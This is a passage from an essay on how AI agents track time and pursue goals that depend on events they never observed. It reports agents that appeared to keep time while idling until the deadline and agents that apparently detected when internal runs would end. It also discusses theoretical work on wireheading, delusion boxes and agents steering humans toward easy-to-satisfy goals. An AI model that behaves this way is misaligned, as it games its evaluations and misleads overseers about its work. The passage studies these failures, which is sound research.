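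The models were no better at estimating a task's duration just after finishing it. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8. When it worked as an agent on longer jobs, it underestimated instead, giving 30 seconds for jobs that had run for ten minutes.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked newer models similar questions in October 2026. They tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. Each model ran in its own company's agent program, Claude Code for Fable and Codex for the other two. The models' duration forecasts were still mostly too high, and were typically off by a factor of 3.8 for Sol, 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable.

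This looks like an improvement on GPT-5, but the tasks were also longer. All three models had a median forecast of 15 minutes, while their median durations were between 6 and 13 minutes. A habit of guessing in minutes leads to smaller errors when tasks take minutes. This doesn't fully explain the apparent improvement, because the forecasts also rose roughly in proportion to the actual times.

In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, the newer models seemed much better at estimating how long a finished task had taken, but many agents searched the records of their work for timestamps and tool durations. When these clues were available, Sol was typically off by only 7 per cent. After the researchers removed them, Sol's typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's grew to about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions. On the other tasks, all three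 were off by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.0, perhaps because a longer record still shows how much was done. In a preliminary study in Claude Code, the number of visible events in a record had a correlation of 0.91 with the running time.

The models also differed in whether they detected that they had lost track of time. Without the clues, Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 replies, so the researchers asked again for a best guess. Sol gave a number every time, although its errors were the largest.

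### Guessing the year

A model with no date in its prompt still has evidence about the year, because its training data end at some point. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used two methods to measure what year models infer. They asked some models directly for the current year. They also gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compared the probabilities of "was" and "will" as the next word. The model's implied current year is the year at which "was" stops being more likely than "will".

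In 13 models that had learned only to predict text, the implied year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. When asked directly for the year, such models gave scattered answers. The base version of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, gave years that averaged 2011 and varied by 15 years depending on the wording. After further training on examples of good answers, it always answered 2023, the most common year in those examples. When the researchers shifted every year in the examples by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted by about the same amount.

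A model that answers this way is like the agent in the debtor example that treats every day as day 0. People use a model only after its training ends, and often keep using it for years, so the last year in its data is the earliest plausible current year, not the most likely one.

A developer can correct the answer by writing the year into the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with 351 different years between 1900 and 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B trained on such instructions stated the right year 95 per cent of the time, but its implied year matched the prompt less than 2 per cent of the time and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Larger and newer open models showed the same gap. Three Qwen 3.5 models stated the right year every time, but their implied years were right in 0.6, 1.1 and 53 per cent of cases. The largest model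 tested had 27 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial model.

Editing the model's internal connections could shift either year, but shifting one left the other almost unchanged. This is a problem for testing a language model's time consistency by stating a later date in the prompt, because the model may repeat the new date when asked while other parts of its behaviour still fit the old one. The experiments cover only grammar and direct questions, so they don't show which of the two years would guide a choice between payments.

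### Misreading a clock

Wang and colleagues tested whether models can use timestamps that contradict another clue, the length of a reply. They showed six open models 300 pairs of conversations with replies of very different lengths, and asked which reply in each pair had taken longer to generate. When given no times and told that the same model had generated both replies at a constant speed, the models picked the longer reply 67 to 92 per cent of the time. The researchers then added timestamps, which in some versions showed that the longer reply had taken less time.

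| Model | Correct when times agree with length | Correct when times contradict length | Same, with token counts also shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 80.9% | 26.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 76.8% | 47.7% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 93.5% | 74.0% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 96.6% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, 70B | 99.2% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.1% |

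Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the small models were mostly judging by length even though they had been given the correct times. The last two models in the table, which reason extensively before answering, almost always used the timestamps. This kind of simple misreading therefore seems to be a weakness of older and smaller models.

Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can perceive the passage of time, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. The models were judging a written record of someone else's conversation, and they could answer correctly by comparing two lengths or subtracting one time from another. The study also found that models write shorter answers, without losing accuracy, when a user claims to be in a hurry. But a model could respond to a request to be quick by writing less without being able to estimate how long its answers take.

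A more capable model can read the clock correctly and still start counting from the wrong moment. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5.1 to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. When it ran in Codex, it thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, wrote that it was checking the time to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. They found that Fable generally did most of its thinking first and then counted the requested time from its first look at the clock.

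### Reading the time without acting on it

An agent that has looked up a share price can repeat its answer if the user asks again within a few seconds, but it should check again if an hour has passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) introduces TicToc, a dataset of such cases. It has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, from stock markets, where information goes stale in seconds, to published regulations, where it hardly changes. Each conversation comes in three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the user's last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or use a tool to check, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges clearly favored one option.

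Each of the 18 models received a score that averaged two success rates, one for cases where people wanted a check and one for cases where they did not. A model that guesses, always checks or never checks scores 50 per cent. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55 per cent, because the three versions of a conversation then look the same. With a timestamp on every message, some larger models improved, but none scored above 65 per cent.

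Misreading the timestamps explains little of this, because stating the length of the gap outright, which removed the need to subtract, hardly helped. The models mostly ignored the time. In written reasoning by six Qwen3 models, a timestamp appeared in fewer than 4 per cent of cases and any word about time in 9 to 16 per cent. When Cheng and colleagues added timestamps, most models checked more often whether or not people wanted a check. Models also checked more often in longer conversations, as if they were estimating elapsed time from the number of turns.

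Reminding the models that time passes made little or no difference. Detailed instructions with examples of when to check helped o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models, substantially, but did little for most others. Further training worked much better. The researchers trained several open models of up to 8 billion parameters on about two-thirds of the cases, using direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred of two responses. All of them improved greatly on scenarios they had not seen. Evidently even small models can learn to use a timestamp, though ordinary training had not taught them to. TicToc tested models from 2025 and earlier, and none of the later experiments described here repeats its test on newer ones.

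Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, found that training had a similar effect on decisions with a definite right answer, such as whether stored data have expired. Before this training, a Qwen2.5-3B model chose the right one of four actions in 37 per cent of cases, whether or not its prompt gave the elapsed time. After the researchers trained a small set of added parameters on prompts that included the elapsed time, the model chose correctly in 99 per cent of cases.

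In the main experiment, an outside clock supplied the elapsed seconds, and a small trained component used this number to adjust the model's internal activity directly. The text did not include the time.

| Time supplied to the trained model | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| True elapsed time, fed in directly | 93% |
| Always zero | 55% |
| Elapsed time from a different example | 33% |

When the model received the time from a different example, and that time called for a different one of the four actions, it chose that action about nine times in ten. It therefore used the time signal but could not detect that the signal was wrong. The method was less accurate than a timestamp in the prompt, but text from a user cannot alter the clock reading. The method also generalised poorly to usage limits that reset after a set time. The model had encountered these limits only in combination with other conditions,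 and when one came up on its own, the model was right only 51 per cent of the time. Siavoshian and colleagues note that ordinary program code is more reliable than a language model for simple rules like these.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested how agents use a clock over much longer periods. They told each agent to work on a task for a stated time, from about a minute to 60 hours, and gave every agent access to a clock. They ran each task at three requested lengths, the longest usually 16 times the shortest.

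| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Finished earlier | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Finished later | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical factor by which it missed | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| How much longer it worked when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever the request. Running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code changed little, so the difference comes mainly from the models. Astra was accurate here, but its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.9. An agent can check a clock to keep to a schedule, but not to find out how long a task will take.

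Stopping early does not always lower an agent's score. For nearly two-thirds of the tasks, each agent scored the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest. Stopping early did lower scores on some tasks. For example, Fable scored 36 per cent on one computer-use task when asked to spend 15 minutes, and 100 per cent when asked to spend an hour.

Finishing on time is not always a success either. The researchers read the records of 49 runs in which Astra had finished an agent task on time. Near the end, it was still doing productive work in 11 runs and rechecking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it had apparently finished and then slept until the time was up. Astra kept time well in those 14 runs, but the user had asked for a full period of work.

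An agent that keeps track of time well may also use that ability in ways its developers did not intend. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation into agents that apparently came from OpenAI's internal runs and used an outside signal to find out when those runs would end.

An agent can also make a sensible schedule and still fail to act at the right time. In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents control a simulated home, where they might have to run a device for a set period or cancel a planned action that had become unsafe. Of 15 tasks with timing requirements, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code met all the requirements on 10, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex each did so on 8. With so few tasks, this difference is weak evidence about which model is better. The agents often scheduled an action for later, but when the time came the device was not in the required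 state, or the room had not reached the target conditions by the deadline. To catch such failures, an agent has to check what its scheduled action did.

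## Goals that depend on events the agent never observed

An agent with a perfect clock can still have missed an event that matters to its goal. One of Shah's examples in the exchange with Krueger was the wish to win at least one Olympic medal, with further medals mattering less. Suppose an agent manages Alice's running career and has this wish on her behalf. The agent was switched off during her last race, has not learned the result, and now has to decide whether to enter her in another. The value of another medal depends on the result of the last race, which is part of the history but not part of what the agent observed.

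### Choosing without knowing the past

Decision theory has no special rule for such cases. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage separated the ways the world might be, which the agent may be unsure about, from the consequences it cares about. An act yields a consequence for each way the world might be. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, it chooses as if it gave each way the world might be a probability and each consequence a utility, and then maximised expected utility. The proof does not require the unknown facts to lie in the future, so the agent can assign a probability to the result of a finished race just as it can to the result of one being run tomorrow.

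Suppose Alice's first medal is worth 10 and a second is worth 2. The effort of another race has a value of −3, and she would win it with probability 0.4. The agent assigns probability *q* to her having won her only race so far.

| Last race | Enter her again? | Average value of the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| lost | no | 0 |
| lost | yes | 0.4 × 10 - 3 = 1 |
| won | no | 10 |
| won | yes | 10 + 0.4 × 2 - 3 = 7.8 |

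Entering her gains 1 if she lost the last race and loses 2.2 if she won it. On average, it is worth

(1 - *q*) × 1 - *q* × 2.2 = 1 - 3.2*q*,

so the agent should enter her if *q* is below 0.3125.

The agent can't change whether she has already won a medal, so the 10 for that medal cancels out when the agent compares its options. The last race matters only because it affects how much a new medal would add. If every medal were worth 10, entering her would gain 1 whatever the result of the last race, so the agent could ignore it.

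As with the time, acting only on the most likely possibility would be a mistake. At *q* = 0.4, Alice probably lost, but entering her is worth -0.28 on average.

At *q* = 0.5, entering her is worth -0.6, so the agent should keep her at home, which is worth 0. If it could learn the result first, it would enter her only if she had lost, and would gain 1 half the time, so learning the result is worth 0.5. As with a clock reading, the information is worth most when the agent is indifferent between its options. This happens at *q* = 0.3125, where learning the result is worth about 0.69.

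In this calculation, *q* is the agent's estimate of Alice's record, which Shah compared to Krueger's estimate of the time. Given *q*, the agent has a best action even if it never learns the result.

### Why new evidence does not upset the plan

Suppose *q* is 0.5 and the agent will speak to Alice before it decides. She sounds cheerful with probability 0.8 if she won and 0.2 if she lost.

| How she sounds | Chance | New value of *q* | Worth of entering her |
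|---|---|---|---|
| cheerful | 0.5 | 0.8 | -1.56 |
| gloomy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

The agent's best plan is to enter her only if she sounds gloomy, which is worth 0.18. If she does sound gloomy, entering her will be worth 0.36, so the agent will still want to do it. The value of entering her, averaged over the two ways she might sound, is -0.6, the same as before the conversation.

This is an instance of the law of total expectation, by which the overall average of a quantity equals the weighted average of its averages in each separate case. Let *U* be the utility of the complete history, including the parts the agent did not see, and let π be a plan that gives an action for each observed history. If *o* stands for an observed history that the agent might have at some later decision, then

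value of π = Σₒ Pr(*o*) × E[*U* | *o*, π].

The actions a plan prescribes after a particular *o* affect only the term for that *o*. They can't affect Pr(*o*), which depends on earlier actions. So if a different choice after some possible *o* would do better by *U*, switching to it would raise the sum, and the original plan would not have been the best one. The best plan therefore stays best as evidence arrives.

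The proof does not require the agent to find out what happened. If someone burned the race records tomorrow, the agent could still maximise the same *U* with whatever *q* it had. The proof does require *U* to stay the same and the agent to have perfect recall. The absentminded driver lacks perfect recall and may meet the same *o* twice on one trip, so the effect of changing the plan at *o* is not confined to one separate term of the sum.

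Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, uses the same law to replace the hidden reward at each step with one the agent can see, namely the hidden reward's expected value given the observed history. Every policy keeps the same expected total reward, so the best policies stay the same for an agent that starts with the right probabilities.

### Wanting a medal and wanting to believe in one

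After this replacement, the agent gets 10*q* for a first medal that it did not see, so its reward for that medal depends on how strongly it believes that Alice has won, rather than on whether she has. But as long as it remembers what it has done and updates correctly, it can't expect to raise *q* by choosing what to look at, because the average of its possible new values of *q* always equals the old one. Forging a certificate would not help either, because the agent would know it was fake.

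The two goals lead to different behavior if the reward for believing is not proportional to the probability. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 if its probability that Alice won is at least 0.9, and nothing otherwise. At *q* = 0.5 it would give up as much as 5 of reward to see the result, even if Alice had retired and the result could not affect any decision. If the threshold were 0.5, the agent would already have the 10 and would give up as much as 5 to avoid seeing the result. An agent that wants Alice to have won, and can do nothing more about it, has no reason to give up any reward in either case.

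They also differ if the agent can tamper with its own senses. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to show it anything. They considered four kinds of agent, all idealised learners modelled on AIXI.

- A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observations. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.
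- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined by its observations, programs the box to show the shortest sequence that counts as success.
- An agent that is rewarded for predicting its observations makes them easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can. It doesn't use the box all the time, because the box hides the observations that would rule hypotheses out.

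For the reinforcement learning agent, let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing and *r* the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. The agent expects at least *P* per step from using the box and at most *Pr* + (1 - *P*) from leaving it alone, since no reward exceeds 1. It will therefore use the box once *P* is above 1/(2 - *r*), which is two-thirds if *r* is 0.5. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not claim to have proved them all.

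An agent rewarded whenever its screen shows a medal beside Alice's name would have a reason to change the screen. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed to remove this incentive by calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from what the model implies about the world. Hibbard gives the example of a dog owner who can't see the dogs but infers that they are resting in the kitchen. The owner cares about how the dogs are, not about seeing them.

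Hibbard tested the proposal on two small artificial worlds. In one, the agent observes a variable that is set to true or false at random every four steps. The agent earns 1 whenever its last action matches the variable's current value. By watching the variable, it can be right on three steps out of four and guess the fourth correctly half the time, for an average of 0.875. The agent can also overwrite its sensor to always show a match, and a utility based on observations would then be 1 at every step. But under the agent's model, it would lose track of the real variable and be right only half the time, so it leaves the sensor alone.

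The agent in this example protects its sensor because it needs the information to act well. As Hibbard notes, if the world were deterministic and the agent had learned exactly how it worked, further observation would add nothing to its utility. Further observation would also add nothing to the utility of Alice's agent after she retires. Caring about the fact removes an agent's motive to deceive itself, but gives it a motive to seek the truth only when the truth would help it decide.

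Hibbard's formula also has a technical weakness because it uses only the most probable model. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.6 to a model in which Alice lost and 0.4 to one in which she won. The formula then counts her medal as worth 0 instead of its expected value of 4. If Alice sounded cheerful, the probability that she won would rise to 0.73, and the formula would count the full 10. Under the model in which she lost, she would sound cheerful with probability 0.2, so the agent would expect to gain 2 just from calling her. This is the threshold problem again, and averaging over all the models, weighted by probability, avoids it.

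An agent may also be uncertain about its goal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) agrees with Hibbard that a utility based on the world's real state gives an agent no incentive to delude itself. But it warns that an agent still learning its utility function could shift the evidence towards functions that are easier to satisfy. For example, if Alice's agent learned her wishes by asking her, it might phrase its questions in a way that led her to say medals didn't matter.

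*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an agent that learns its reward function as it acts should do so only by learning facts about its environment. Facts about the past suit this well because the agent can't alter them. If the agent's goal is whatever Alice wanted before it first spoke to her, it can learn the goal by asking her questions but can't change it. Tying the goal to her earlier wishes, which the agent never observed, therefore makes the agent safer in this case.

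### The case for rewarding observations

A designer who bases utility on a model has to describe a medal before the agent has learned the model. The description may match nothing in the model, or several things. Hibbard accepts that the method can't work in an arbitrary environment, and that it is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment. A reward signal requires no description, because Alice can press a button when she is satisfied, even if neither she nor the designer could define what satisfies her.

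*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) quotes Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward signal that the agent receives. Hibbard replies that a signal that reliably indicates what the agent should be doing already contains a lot of knowledge about the environment. This is a fair theoretical point, but in practice people can often recognise a good result that they could not have specified in advance.

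An agent that relies on its model is also exposed to errors in the model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard answers that a bad model causes much simpler failures anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. But reward signals go wrong too. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes agents that come to prefer situations in which a faulty sensor reports a high reward when the true reward is low.

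A designer can combine the two approaches by treating the signal as evidence about the fact. Alice's agent would then treat her pressing the button as good evidence that she was satisfied, but it would gain nothing by pressing the button itself.

### Rewards that depend on history

The wish for a first medal is also a problem for standard reinforcement learning, even if the agent sees every race. In an MDP, the reward depends on the current state and action, and a state in which Alice wins a race does not show whether she has won before.

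Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, dealt with such rewards in 1996 by attaching them to statements about the past. Their logic adds a few words to ordinary logic, including "previously", which refers to the step before, and "once", which means at some time up to now. The agent collects a reward at every step at which the corresponding statement is true. Alice's goal needs two of these statements:

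- Alice wins now: reward 2.
- Alice wins now, and it was not previously the case that she had once won: reward 8.

Her first win satisfies both statements and earns 10, and any later win earns 2.

Bacchus and colleagues show that "achieve this goal" can mean several things. A designer can reward only the first success, every step from the first success onwards, or one success in every *k* steps. Rewarding every step at which Alice is a medallist gives the agent a stronger reason to win early than rewarding only the first win.

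Their algorithm then turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. For each statement, it works out what must have been true one step earlier for the statement to be true now. "Alice has once won" is true now if she wins now or if it was true one step earlier. The algorithm therefore needs to add only one yes-or-no value to the state for this statement. Like the running total that Moghimi and colleagues add for investors, this value records only the part of the past that affects the goal.

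*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) represents such rewards as a small diagram that the agent can use while learning. A reward machine has a finite number of states, moves between them when certain events happen, and gives a reward for each move. Alice's machine has two states, "no medal yet" and "medal". A win in "no medal yet" gives a reward of 10 and moves the machine to "medal", where every further win gives 2. Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions, but they can't keep an unlimited count because they have finitely many states. For example, no reward machine could reward Alice for having more wins than losses over a career of any length.

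An agent that misses a race no longer knows which state the reward machine is in. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that the problem is then equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden state combines the environment's state with the machine's. In principle, the agent can keep a belief about the machine's state just as it does about the time.

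Li and colleagues also show how easily an agent can get this belief wrong. In one of their tasks, a robot has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from pyrite and has only a rough probability that each square contains gold. Li and colleagues compared three ways of estimating whether the robot already has gold.

| Method | How the robot estimates whether it has gold | What it tended to do |
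|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | treats a square as gold if the probability is at least 0.5 | dug at a nearby square rated 0.6, which held pyrite, and went straight to the depot |
| Independent updates | treats every dig as a separate chance of finding gold | dug at the same square again and again |
| Linked updates | counts each square only once | dug at several different squares |

With independent updates, digging repeatedly at a square rated 0.3 raises the robot's belief to 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two, and 0.92 after seven. But the square either has gold or does not, so the belief should never rise above 0.3. In another task, a robot had to make sure a kitchen was clean before leaving the house. With independent updates, it often stayed in the hallway without looking into the kitchen, while its belief that the chores were done kept rising.

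Li and colleagues trained these robots on the true rewards. The robots look as if they wanted to believe in gold and clean kitchens because they updated their beliefs incorrectly. Giving an agent a goal about facts therefore does not prevent this if the agent miscalculates what its evidence implies.

In three harder tasks, including the kitchen, Li and colleagues trained a network to estimate the reward machine's state from the whole observed history. Agents that used this network did almost as well as agents that received the true events, while agents with a general-purpose memory and no reward machine made little progress. However, the network has to learn from examples labelled with the machine's true state.

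*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) removes another assumption, that the designer supplies the reward machine. The agent learns the machine from unreliable reports of events, keeps a belief about the machine's state, and looks for a new machine when its experience no longer fits the current one. It did about as well as agents with hand-built machines and better than agents that relied on a recurrent network. However, it found out whether it had completed each task, so it could tell when its machine was wrong.

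### When the agent never sees its reward

Kosoy shows what can go wrong if an agent never finds out how well it has done. At each step, the agent presses one of two buttons. One puts a hidden device into a state worth 1, and the other puts it into a state worth 0. The device starts in a state worth 0.5. The agent considers both arrangements of the buttons equally likely, and it always observes the same thing, whichever button it presses.

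Whatever the agent does, it can expect 0.5 per step, for a total of 5 with γ = 0.9. An agent that knew which button was which would get 9.5. Kosoy calls this difference of 4.5 regret, and no amount of experience reduces it. Expected utility theory still applies, and it implies that either button is fine. But the theory only covers how an agent should use the beliefs it has, and does not guarantee that they will improve.

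Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value conceals this problem. The reward becomes 0.5 at every step, even for the agent that knows the buttons, so the regret seems to be zero. Kosoy therefore does not use this replacement when studying learning.

Kosoy instead restricts the goals. The reward may depend only on how the world would respond to the agent's future actions, so two situations have the same reward if no experiment could tell them apart. Kosoy proves that for every continuous reward of this kind that respects probabilities, some experiment gives an estimate of the reward that is correct on average. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight may not know which metal is heavier, but it can weigh a ball. For problems like this, where the agent sees the state but not its reward, Kosoy proves that an agent can learn to do nearly as well as one that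 knew the environment. Its average shortfall approaches zero as γ approaches 1, provided that the experiments don't take too long on average and the possible environments satisfy some technical conditions.

Alice's medal meets this restriction if a record of the race survives, because the agent can look up the result. If no trace of the result is left, the agent's future observations would be the same under either result, so Kosoy's reward would be the same too. Kosoy compares caring about such differences to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence doesn't affect anything the agent could observe.

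The comparison is a good reason not to expect an agent to learn such a goal, but it doesn't show that the goal is incoherent. People care whether a friend read their last letter before the friend died, even if they will never know. At *q* = 0.5, the right choice for Alice's agent is still to keep her at home, though the agent can't check whether 0.5 was a sensible probability.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that see their rewards only some of the time, for instance when a human supervisor is present. The reward exists whether or not the agent sees it, as Alice's medal does. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such a problem "hopeless" if the agent can never see any rewards. If only some rewards are permanently hidden, Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent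 assume the worst about them. In their example, going up leads to gold bars, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. After enough attempts to find out, it stops going left and takes the gold bars.

Their algorithm explores until it has seen all the observable rewards, and they prove a limit on how much experience it needs before its policy is nearly optimal under the worst-case assumption. The agent needs no probabilities for things it can't check, but it can be far too cautious. A new medal for Alice is worth 10 or 2, depending on her last race. If her agent could never find out which, it would assume 2 and never enter her again, because a 0.4 chance of 2 is worth only 0.8, less than the cost of 3. At *q* = 0.01, it would give up an average gain of 0.97.

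An agent can also miss events because they happen after it stops existing. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a robot bodyguard that can save its client only by stepping in front of the bullets. If the robot's destruction always counts as the same state, with one fixed reward, the robot can't prefer a death that saves the client to one that doesn't. Kosoy notes that one could allow many such states, which have different rewards but which the robot can't tell apart, but that this would remove any guarantee that it can learn.

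Wyeth and Hutter face a related choice in extending AIXI from rewards to utilities over everything the agent does and perceives. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict its observations only up to a certain step. One can interpret this as either a chance that the agent dies at that step or complete ignorance about what comes next. If it means death, the designer must assign a value to histories that end there. For the bodyguard, a reasonable value would be the probability that the client survives, given everything the robot did and saw before it died.

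## Whether describing outcomes in more detail can remove any inconsistency

Alice's wish for a first medal makes sense once the outcome includes her past wins, but adding detail in this way can make sense of almost any behaviour. Any agent with a fixed rule for choosing actions can be modelled as receiving a reward of 1 at each step where it follows the rule and 0 where it doesn't. With γ = 0.9, always following the rule earns 10 and breaking it once at the first step earns 9, so the agent's policy is optimal. Its preferences are also consistent, because its discount weights are geometric. If the rule depends on the date or on past events, a modeller can add these to the state. But if this is allowed for every agent, calling an agent consistent gives no information about it.

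### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah raised this objection in a 2018 post, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the year before the exchange with Krueger. Coherence arguments aim to show that anyone who departs from expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes certainly does better. Dougherty (2011) gives a standard example in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*. Jones prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry, strawberry to vanilla, and vanilla to chocolate. She starts with vanilla and pays a trader a little money for strawberry. She then swaps the strawberry for chocolate and the chocolate for her original vanilla. She wanted every trade, but ends up with the same ice cream and less money.

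Now suppose the description of each outcome includes the flavour Jones turned down. "Chocolate instead of strawberry" is then a different outcome from "chocolate instead of vanilla". No outcome appears in more than one of her comparisons, so her preferences no longer form a cycle.

Shah was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had argued that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates Shah's reply as two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising some utility function therefore does not show that a system has goals in the ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the first premise with a creature that only twitches, which maximises a utility function that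 rewards exactly those twitches. The article still holds that coherence arguments push agents towards having goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that Shah is broadly correct, though the issue is more complex than Shah's post suggests.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes two ways to respond. One is to restrict what may count as part of an outcome. The other is to accept that any behaviour fits the theory, and to use the theory only to organise what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires. On the second view, no agent can be inconsistent, so anyone who wants to criticise an agent for postponing a reward forever needs to restrict what counts as part of an outcome.

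### The mother's coin

Some redescriptions seem reasonable. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, imagines a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either one outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin argues that their mother should toss again, because a moment ago she preferred a toss to giving Abigail the treat. She refuses, because he has had his chance.

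Suppose the outcome includes only which child gets the treat, and that either outcome is worth 1. A toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the same as giving the treat to either child directly, so no utility function over these outcomes can express her preference for the toss. If she acted on that preference every time, she would toss again after every toss and neither child would get the treat.

The problem disappears if the outcome also includes how the children were treated. Let the treat be worth 1.2 after a fair toss and 1 otherwise. Before the toss, tossing is worth 1.2 and giving the treat away directly is worth 1. After the toss, giving it to Abigail is worth 1.2, and a second toss would only add delay. The state needs one more yes-or-no value to record whether a fair toss has taken place.

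Bradley and Stefansson illustrate preferences of this kind with a 1967 example from the economist Peter Diamond. Machina makes the more general point that after someone has borne a risk, the outcomes that didn't happen can still affect what they should choose next.

Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, defends the opposite view, that at any point in a decision tree the decision maker "is really faced only with the continuation subtree". Hammond places three requirements on a rule for making decisions:

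- It must cover every finite decision tree.
- What it prescribes at a point must be the same whether one looks at the whole tree or only at what remains.
- If two trees offer the same possible consequences with the same probabilities, it must lead to the same consequences in both.

Hammond shows that any such rule ranks prospects in a way that satisfies the independence condition. Under this condition, if two prospects are equally good, they remain equally good when each is mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportions. The mother is indifferent between giving the treat to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin. If each option is mixed half and half with giving it to Abigail, then under the first Abigail gets the treat for certain, and the second becomes a coin toss between the children. By independence, these are equally good, but the mother prefers the toss. After the toss, she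 has the same options as before, so under Hammond's rule she would make the same choice again.

However, this applies only if the consequences leave out fairness, and Hammond allows them to include anything of ethical relevance. If a past resolution matters, for example, it belongs in the consequences. The hyperbolic agent that joined the gym valued the rest of its plan at -1 and going home at 0. If breaking a resolution lowered the value of going home by 2, going home would be worth -2 and the agent would exercise. Hammond accepts that consequentialism can become a tautology if the consequences keep expanding, but would rather debate which consequences to include.

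Once "after a fair toss" is part of the consequence, Hammond's theory lets the mother refuse a second toss, as Machina's does. Machina lets her preferences depend on the past, while Hammond would include the relevant part of the past in the consequences.

The problem with Hammond's approach is that the rule must cover every possible tree, including one that would offer a direct choice between "treat after a fair toss" and "treat without a toss", although nobody can choose whether a toss has already happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem in Savage's theory. If drinking lemonade in hot weather is one of the outcomes, the theory requires the agent to rank an act that produces this outcome when the weather is cold. The more detail the outcomes contain, the more of these impossible acts the agent has to rank.

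### What a rational agent could care about

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes may count as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. The mother's preferences pass this test, because a fair chance is a reasonable thing to care about. Jones's preferences pass only if there is some reason to care which flavour she turned down. If there isn't, "chocolate instead of strawberry" and "chocolate instead of vanilla" are the same outcome, and her preferences form a cycle again.

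Broome used this limit to argue against the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. Its supporters can't reject any distinction as unreasonable, so they can't rule out the redescriptions that make every set of preferences coherent. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* replies that standard decision theory already assumes that the description of a problem captures what is relevant to the agent. On the paper's account, Jones is coherent if she cares what she turned down, because each trade then gave her something she valued and she did not lose her money for nothing.

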